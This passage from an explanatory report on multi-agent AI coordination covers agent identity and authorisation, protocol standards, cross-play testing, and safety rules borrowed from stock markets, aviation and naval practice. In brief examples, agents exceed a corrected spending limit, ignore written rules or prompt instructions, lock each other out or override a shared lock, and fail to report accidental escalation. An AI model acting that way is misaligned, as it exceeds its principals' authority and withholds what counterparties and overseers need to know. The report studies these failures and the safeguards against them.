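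Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit rules help models that carry out the task badly, while bonuses help models that are unwilling to share. Their results only partly fit this. GPT-5 mini reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered every request automatically, but only 19% when the program made the requests and GPT-5 mini had to answer them. Its main problem was sharing, yet the explicit rules helped it more than the bonus did. One of those rules was to send information on request, so a plain instruction can overcome some reluctance to share, though it was not enough with o3.

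The automated test may also have caused problems. In the original game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but its result fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests. The model may have struggled with the number of requests rather than become less willing to help.

All eight models date from 2025, and every group consisted of copies of one model. The experiment shows that a short procedure can help agents a great deal, but it did not test whether the procedure would help models from different makers work together. In the maze study, o3's opening message had a similar effect by settling how to describe positions. When agents ignore a written rule, a check built into the system can work better, as it did for the group orders in MAMUBench.

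### Identity, authority and records

Punishing a broken promise requires knowing who broke it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, $\delta$ is the probability of another round. Suppose that an agent that has defected can return under a new name, and that its partner recognises it with probability $m$. If the partner recognises it, the partner defects for the rest of the game. Otherwise the partner cooperates as if nothing had happened. With the earlier payoffs, the threat of punishment deters defection only if

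$$m \geq \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

If another round is 90% likely, the partner needs to recognise only one defector in nine, but if it is 60% likely, the partner needs to recognise two in three. Reliable identity therefore matters most in short relationships, which may be common among agents that meet on the open internet.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes several tools. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for its actions. Certification backs up claims about how the agent behaves. An agent ID distinguishes one running copy from another and can carry information about it. Distinguishing copies matters because a thousand copies of one model may act for a thousand principals, and a seller could not tell from the model's name alone which principal owes it money.

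Some payment companies already identify agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026. The shop and the banks involved can each see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase.

Knowing who an agent acts for does not establish what it is authorised to do. In an example by Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. A few days into the negotiation, someone corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. The seller knew whose agent it was dealing with, and it may already have shipped the goods. Checking the limit again just before the deal would have caught the error. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents write out the agreed terms in a fixed format before they commit, which might reveal that they interpret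 a word differently.

If something still goes wrong, each company usually has only its own half of the record. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the record of what its agents did and add it to a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. Signing stops a company from changing its story later and commits it to a claim that others can compare with their own, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. Munindar Singh wanted something similar from agent languages.

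### The state of standards work

Much of the industry's work on shared protocols now takes place in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025. It hosts MCP and, since August 2026, A2A. It had 247 members that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). MCP's July 2026 revision brought its rules for granting access closer to OAuth and OpenID Connect, two login standards that many websites use. Model Context Protocol (2026) also announced a formal policy for retiring old features, which should give developers more warning before a change breaks their agents.

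Governments have concentrated more on security and identity. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to agents. The framework by Reid and colleagues, which the Australian government commissioned, covers shared vocabulary, conduct and joint testing in more depth. It lists possible controls and lets each organisation choose among them.

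More than 150 organisations back the A2A protocol, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that companies use it in supply chains and financial services. But the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely had agents that coordinated by design. Some of their outward-facing systems combined several components, which typically passed a task from one to the next without any back-and-forth. Although the consultations covered only a selection of firms, they suggest that few companies have much experience of how such protocols work between agents with different owners.

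Reid and colleagues also warn that large vendors may adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently. Two products could then both nominally support A2A but fail to work together, and only connecting them would reveal the problem.

### Tests with partners the developer has not seen

Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Testing an agent with copies of itself is not much better. The Hanabi agents of 2020 did very well with their own copies but very badly with separately trained partners. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company without access to its partners' agents could use copies of its own agent as stand-ins. The Hanabi result is a good reason to use agents from other makers instead.

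Melting Pot, a set of tests that Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2021, measures how well agents do with partners they have not trained with. The organisers train a group of background agents and withhold them from developers. Developers can train their own agents in the same games, but those agents can play only with each other during training. In the test, the new agents take some of the places and the background agents take the rest. The new agents are the majority in some scenarios, while in others they are visitors in a group with settled habits. The second version, from 2022, has more than 50 games and 256 test scenarios.

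The score is the average reward of the new agents, so an agent can score well by exploiting the background agents. That may suit its developer, but a company choosing agents for a shared system would also want to know how the background agents did.

Concordia applies a similar idea to language models. Agents describe in words what they want to do, and another language model decides what happens. In a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, entrants built agents for situations such as haggling over a price, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. The organisers tested how well these agents found outcomes that benefited everyone, including with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith et al., 2025) reports that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation,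 especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The models of 2024 are long outdated, so the contest's method is now more useful than its results.

### Building a cross-play table

A company that knows which agents it will meet can test every pairing and put the results in a cross-play table. In the invented example below, the row shows which agent opens the conversation, and each cell gives the percentage of tasks the pair completes.

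| Opens | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 40 |
| B | 66 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 44 | 67 | 72 |

The diagonal shows each agent's score with its own copy. A and B average 70 over both orders, 5 points below the average of their scores with copies. They do better when A opens, so the company could let A go first. A and C average 42, which is 34 points below the average of their scores with copies and far below either score alone. Neither agent is weak, so a mismatch is the most likely explanation, and the conversations between A and C are the ones to read.

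The tools, instructions and time limits should be the same in every cell of the table, so that differences in set-up aren't mistaken for differences between agents. Each cell also needs enough runs. Davidson and colleagues ran each mixed pair at least 50 times. With 50 runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference between two cells four times out of five takes about 400 runs in each.

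A's developer should leave some partners out of the table until the end. If the developer keeps adjusting A until it works with B and C, the scores will measure how well A has adapted to those two and may be a poor predictor of how it will do with an unfamiliar agent. The developer can check this by testing A with a few agents that played no part in the adjustments.

The table also goes out of date when a maker replaces an agent, and every cell in that agent's row and column needs a new test. With ten agents, that means 19 of 100 cells, or 7,600 runs at 400 per cell. Skipping these tests is risky even if the new version is more capable, since it may cooperate far less than its predecessor, as Affonso found.

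A company may not know that a partner's agent has changed. An A2A card has a field for the agent's version, but the protocol doesn't require the maker to name the underlying model. A contract can require notice before a new model goes live, so that both sides have time to rerun their tests. Without a contract, a company's best protection may be to repeat a small set of test conversations regularly and look for sudden changes in the results.

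## Pauses, speed limits and right-of-way rules

Testing helps when a company knows which agents its own will meet. Some rules from stock markets, aviation and naval practice protect parties even when they know almost nothing about each other, because the rules depend on things everyone can observe, such as a falling price or an aircraft's altitude.

### Trading pauses in the United States

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading in US shares after a large fall in the S&P 500 index. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the current thresholds, measured from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for at least 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any hour ends trading for the day.

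A second rule, limit up-limit down, keeps trades in each individual share within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for cheaper shares and for large companies near the close. A large company's share that has averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best bid rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there. Otherwise trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

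In the crash of 6 May 2010, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. A 5% price band would have prevented this, with the first limit at about $38. A five-minute pause would also interrupt a program like Waddell & Reed's, which sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, because volume would be zero during the pause.

According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), share prices reached a limit 97,195 times that year, and 10,763 of those cases led to a trading pause. The other 89% resolved within 15 seconds without one. Nobody knows how many of those price moves would have been harmless without the rule.

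The bands have so far applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. US exchanges will start trading overnight on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Because fewer people trade at night, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider, fixed bands for those hours. The bands are generally based on two prices, the official close and the last sale at 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $50 and last sells at $52, it can trade between $40 and $62.40. Reaching a limit will not cause an automatic pause, but the share's main exchange can halt trading in it for the rest of the night.

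### More than a thousand pauses in one morning

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after heavy selling in Asia. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, there were 1,278 trading pauses that day. Of these, 1,058 affected exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single one.

The rule stopped trading as intended, but the exchanges had no common procedure for restarting it. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* explains that some exchanges returned waiting orders to brokers while others kept them, and that exchanges set the first new price in different ways. NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview* adds that, under the old rules, other exchanges could resume trading in a share after ten minutes even if its main exchange had not reopened it.

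Many funds paused again soon after reopening. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 90 had at least one pause, 50 had more than four and one had 11. In *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, Nadig (2015) notes that 60% of all pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. The bands limit moves in both directions, so they also delayed the recovery.

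The prices of funds that should have traded at almost the same price diverged. In two funds that track the S&P 500, the gap between the best bid and the best offer grew to about six times its usual size. In a third, where trading paused twice, the gap grew to more than 250 times its usual size between the pauses.

ICI represents investment funds, so it had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the funds. Poor coordination cannot be the whole explanation, because the first pauses came before any reopening. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by Gerig and Murphy, traces the funds' pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of traders willing to buy or sell, much as in 2010.

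The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered, partly because it relied on the S&P 500 index, which was using old prices. Many shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, and the index used their Friday closing prices until they did. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC's summary, reports that the index fell by at most 5.2%, while SPY, a fund that tracks it, fell by 7.8%. With current prices, the index might well have passed the breaker's 7% threshold.

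Regulators fixed the reopening rule in January 2017. A pause now lasts until the share's main exchange has reopened trading, even if that takes more than ten minutes (Federal Register, 2017), so every exchange waits for the same signal.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. The index triggered both halts that day and again on 7 January. On the morning of the 7th, according to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the index was down 5% by 9:42. After the pause, its loss reached 7% in about two minutes, and trading ended at 9:59. The regulator suspended the system that night.

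The regulator blamed a "magnet effect". An investor who wants to sell today and expects trading to stop soon has a reason to sell at once, and if many investors do this, they push the price to the threshold. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the thresholds were too low and too close together. After a first pause in the US, the index has to fall another six percentage points before trading stops again, compared with two in China.

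Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model where rational investors produce a magnet effect, in which prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold. A circuit breaker in this model can still be beneficial overall if much of the trading is irrational speculation. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the Chinese halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility.

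The US experience in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, was more favourable. A 7% fall in the index stopped trading on four days, after only one market-wide halt in the previous three decades. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed these halts, concluded that they calmed the market without causing harm. WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. On 16 March the index closed 12% down, one percentage point short of the second threshold. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, and we can't know what would have happened without the halts. But together with the Chinese case, the results suggest that a pause does more harm if people expect a longer one to follow almost immediately.

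Safety rules can also interfere with each other. Chinese shares also have individual daily price limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, in a small group of shares, the pull of these limits on prices was six times as strong by one measure when the index was within 3% of the market-wide circuit breaker's threshold.

### Limits on each order and tests before use

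A pause begins after prices have moved, whereas pre-trade controls check each order before it reaches an exchange and block it if, for example, it is far too large or its price is absurd. In the US, the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to run such checks on their own and their customers' orders. A similar cap on prices would have stopped the two booksellers' programs long before a textbook cost $23.7 million, and neither program would have needed information about why the other kept raising its price.

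A control helps only if it works and people follow it. The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight Capital's order system failed in 2012, and the SEC later fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply across Europe, most of all in the Nordic countries.

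The EU also requires firms to test trading algorithms before using them and after any substantial change. Firms must check that an algorithm works with each exchange's systems, and test once a year whether their own systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. They must also be able to cancel all their orders at once. The US has no testing requirement as general as the EU's, though FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, recommended testing in 2015.

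A firm can pass all these tests and still take part in a spiral. Recorded market data do not react to the algorithm under test, so replaying them cannot show what happens when another firm's program responds. The tests are better at catching faults within a single firm, like Knight's.

### Removing the reward for speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that markets reward tiny speed advantages because they process orders one at a time. If news raises a share's value to $10.03 while it is still on offer at $10.01, the trader who is fastest, even by a millionth of a second, can buy it at the old price.

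They propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trades them all at a single price that balances supply and demand. The fast traders must now outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.03 and leaves little profit from the old offer. The seller also usually has time to cancel it. If one trader is faster by $d$ and each auction collects orders for a period $T$, the lead matters only if the news arrives in the last $d$ of that period, which happens a fraction

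$$\frac{d}{T}$$

of the time. With a lead of a ten-thousandth of a second and an auction every tenth of a second, that is one time in 1,000.

Budish and colleagues found that as trading firms got faster, the typical opportunity to profit from a price gap between the E-mini and SPY shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later measured firms' races to take such opportunities on the London Stock Exchange. For the largest companies, races occurred about once a minute in each stock and made up about 20% of trading volume. They estimate that ending the races would lower investors' cost of trading by 17%.

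These studies show the cost of racing more directly than the benefits of batch auctions. An exchange cannot end the races alone if the same shares still trade continuously elsewhere. Exchanges also earn money by selling faster connections and data, so they have little reason to change. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long used auctions every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. Auctions alone would not have stopped the 2010 crash either, since a seller that ignores the price can exhaust the buyers in an auction too.

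A speed bump is a smaller change. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through a long coil of cable. This gives IEX time to update certain waiting orders whose prices automatically follow the wider market. Without those updates, the delay would not help, because the fastest trader would still arrive first. Other speed bumps delay only traders who accept an offer, which gives those who made it time to cancel. Critics object that this lets some firms show prices they may never honour. In 2020 the SEC rejected such a plan by the exchange Cboe EDGA because it treated traders unequally.

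Acting at the same moment would also remove the effect of unequal speed in the earlier example of two shops. The programs could still collude, because they could punish a price cut in the next round.

### Opposite manoeuvres in the air

Aircraft cannot pause in mid-air. If two are on a collision course, one should climb and the other descend, so their crews face an anti-coordination game and have only a few seconds to choose. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) solves this by assigning each aircraft a direction.

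1. About once a second, TCAS sends out a radio signal, and the equipment on nearby aircraft replies with its altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance.
2. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two airliners 9 nautical miles apart that approach each other at 900 knots have 36 seconds.
3. When 15 to 35 seconds remain, depending on altitude, TCAS chooses whether its own aircraft should climb or descend.
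4. It sends that choice to the other aircraft, whose TCAS must then choose the opposite.
5. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher address reverses. Every aircraft has a unique 24-bit address, so there is never a tie.

The crews do not need to share a language or guess each other's plans. Comparing addresses would also let the two identical robots in the earlier example pick different charging bays every time, and would free the two Waymo cars that waited for each other.

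### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

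If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Either rule would probably have kept the aircraft apart. The controller was working alone, had no display of the TCAS instructions, and missed the Boeing crew's radio message about its descent.

The German investigators found that the international rules, national rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew was not simply ignoring a clear rule. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had narrowly avoided a collision after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, and controllers to stop directing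 an aircraft once its crew reports a TCAS instruction. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing its instructions when the other aircraft does the opposite of what it should.

### Incidents at sea

TCAS works partly because neither crew wants a collision. Rival navies' interests overlap less. In the 1960s, US and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, cut across each other's path and pointed weapons at each other. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments agreed that their ships would follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, keep clear of ships they were watching, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. They also agreed to signal manoeuvres and to meet yearly to discuss incidents.

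The agreement did not limit the size of the US or Soviet navy or settle where their ships could sail, and each navy had to discipline its own captains. Sean Lynn-Jones reviewed its record in 1985, judged it a success and found that serious incidents had become much less frequent. Better relations in the 1970s may have helped too. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two US warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right of passage there.

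Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, propose a similar agreement in which states would settle in advance how autonomous military systems, such as uncrewed ships and aircraft, behave when they meet. A human captain who sees an odd manoeuvre can hesitate or call the other ship, but a machine may just carry out its program. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, no model told its opponent that an escalation was accidental, so a duty to report accidents could prompt disclosures that the models did not make on their own.

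The idea remains a proposal. Under the closest existing text, a political declaration on military AI that the US launched in 2023, states should test their systems and keep them under responsible human command. The declaration is not binding and has no rules for encounters. Verification would also be harder than in 1972, when a captain could see where a gun was pointing. States could check whether a drone kept its distance, but not whether its software would always make it do so.

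### What software agents would need

| Rule | Difference it addresses | Who enforces it | What software agents would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Speed, and reactions that feed on each other | All connected marketplaces together | A safe state in which to stop, and one signal for restarting |
| Order limits and tests | Training, and objectives that ignore price | Brokers and regulators | A checkpoint that agents cannot bypass |
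| Batch auction | Speed | The marketplace | Tasks that can wait for the next round |
| Tie-break by address | Training, including habits that are too similar | Whoever approves or hosts the agents | Unique addresses that agents cannot choose |
| Incident agreement | Objectives | The principals themselves | Visible conduct, and principals who want to avoid accidents |

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes circuit breakers, among other safeguards, for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Pausing an agent is more complicated than pausing trading in a share. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Other agents may also depend on the one that stopped. In October 2016, for example, trading programs lost their reference price because the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had paused trading in sterling futures.

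Batch auctions would address a problem that Microsoft researchers found in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market of language-model agents. The buyers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. The models tested are now outdated, but the remedy does not depend on which model is used. If the marketplace held all offers for 30 seconds and then showed them together in random order, a seller that answered in four seconds would have no advantage over one that took ten.

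The EU has begun to apply its trading rules to AI. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, covers pre-trade controls and testing and touches on AI. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm determines even one feature of an order, such as its price, whether or not a person intervenes. So a firm could not escape the rules by having someone approve an AI agent's orders. The briefing is not binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out, but the rules it interprets are.

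Tie-breaks by address would be easy to build. They can help even the agent that has to yield, because always waiting can have a better outcome than choosing at random, as in the earlier example of two players competing for a resource. But an agent that could choose its own address would pick one that always gave it priority, and the marketplace may need to rotate priority to keep the rule fair. The software that carries out the agents' actions should enforce the rule, because some models might ignore it, as Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the random numbers in its prompts.

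Agents would also need a shared order of precedence. Suppose a server uses a lock to let only one agent at a time change a program, and a user tells a waiting agent to finish by five o'clock whatever happens. If that agent puts its user first while the other relies on the lock, the lock protects neither agent's work. In Anthropic's migration experiment, the agents had access rights that let them lock each other out. If only the server could lock agents out, and it asked a person to decide between incompatible instructions, it would not have to rely on each agent to put the rule above its user's wishes.
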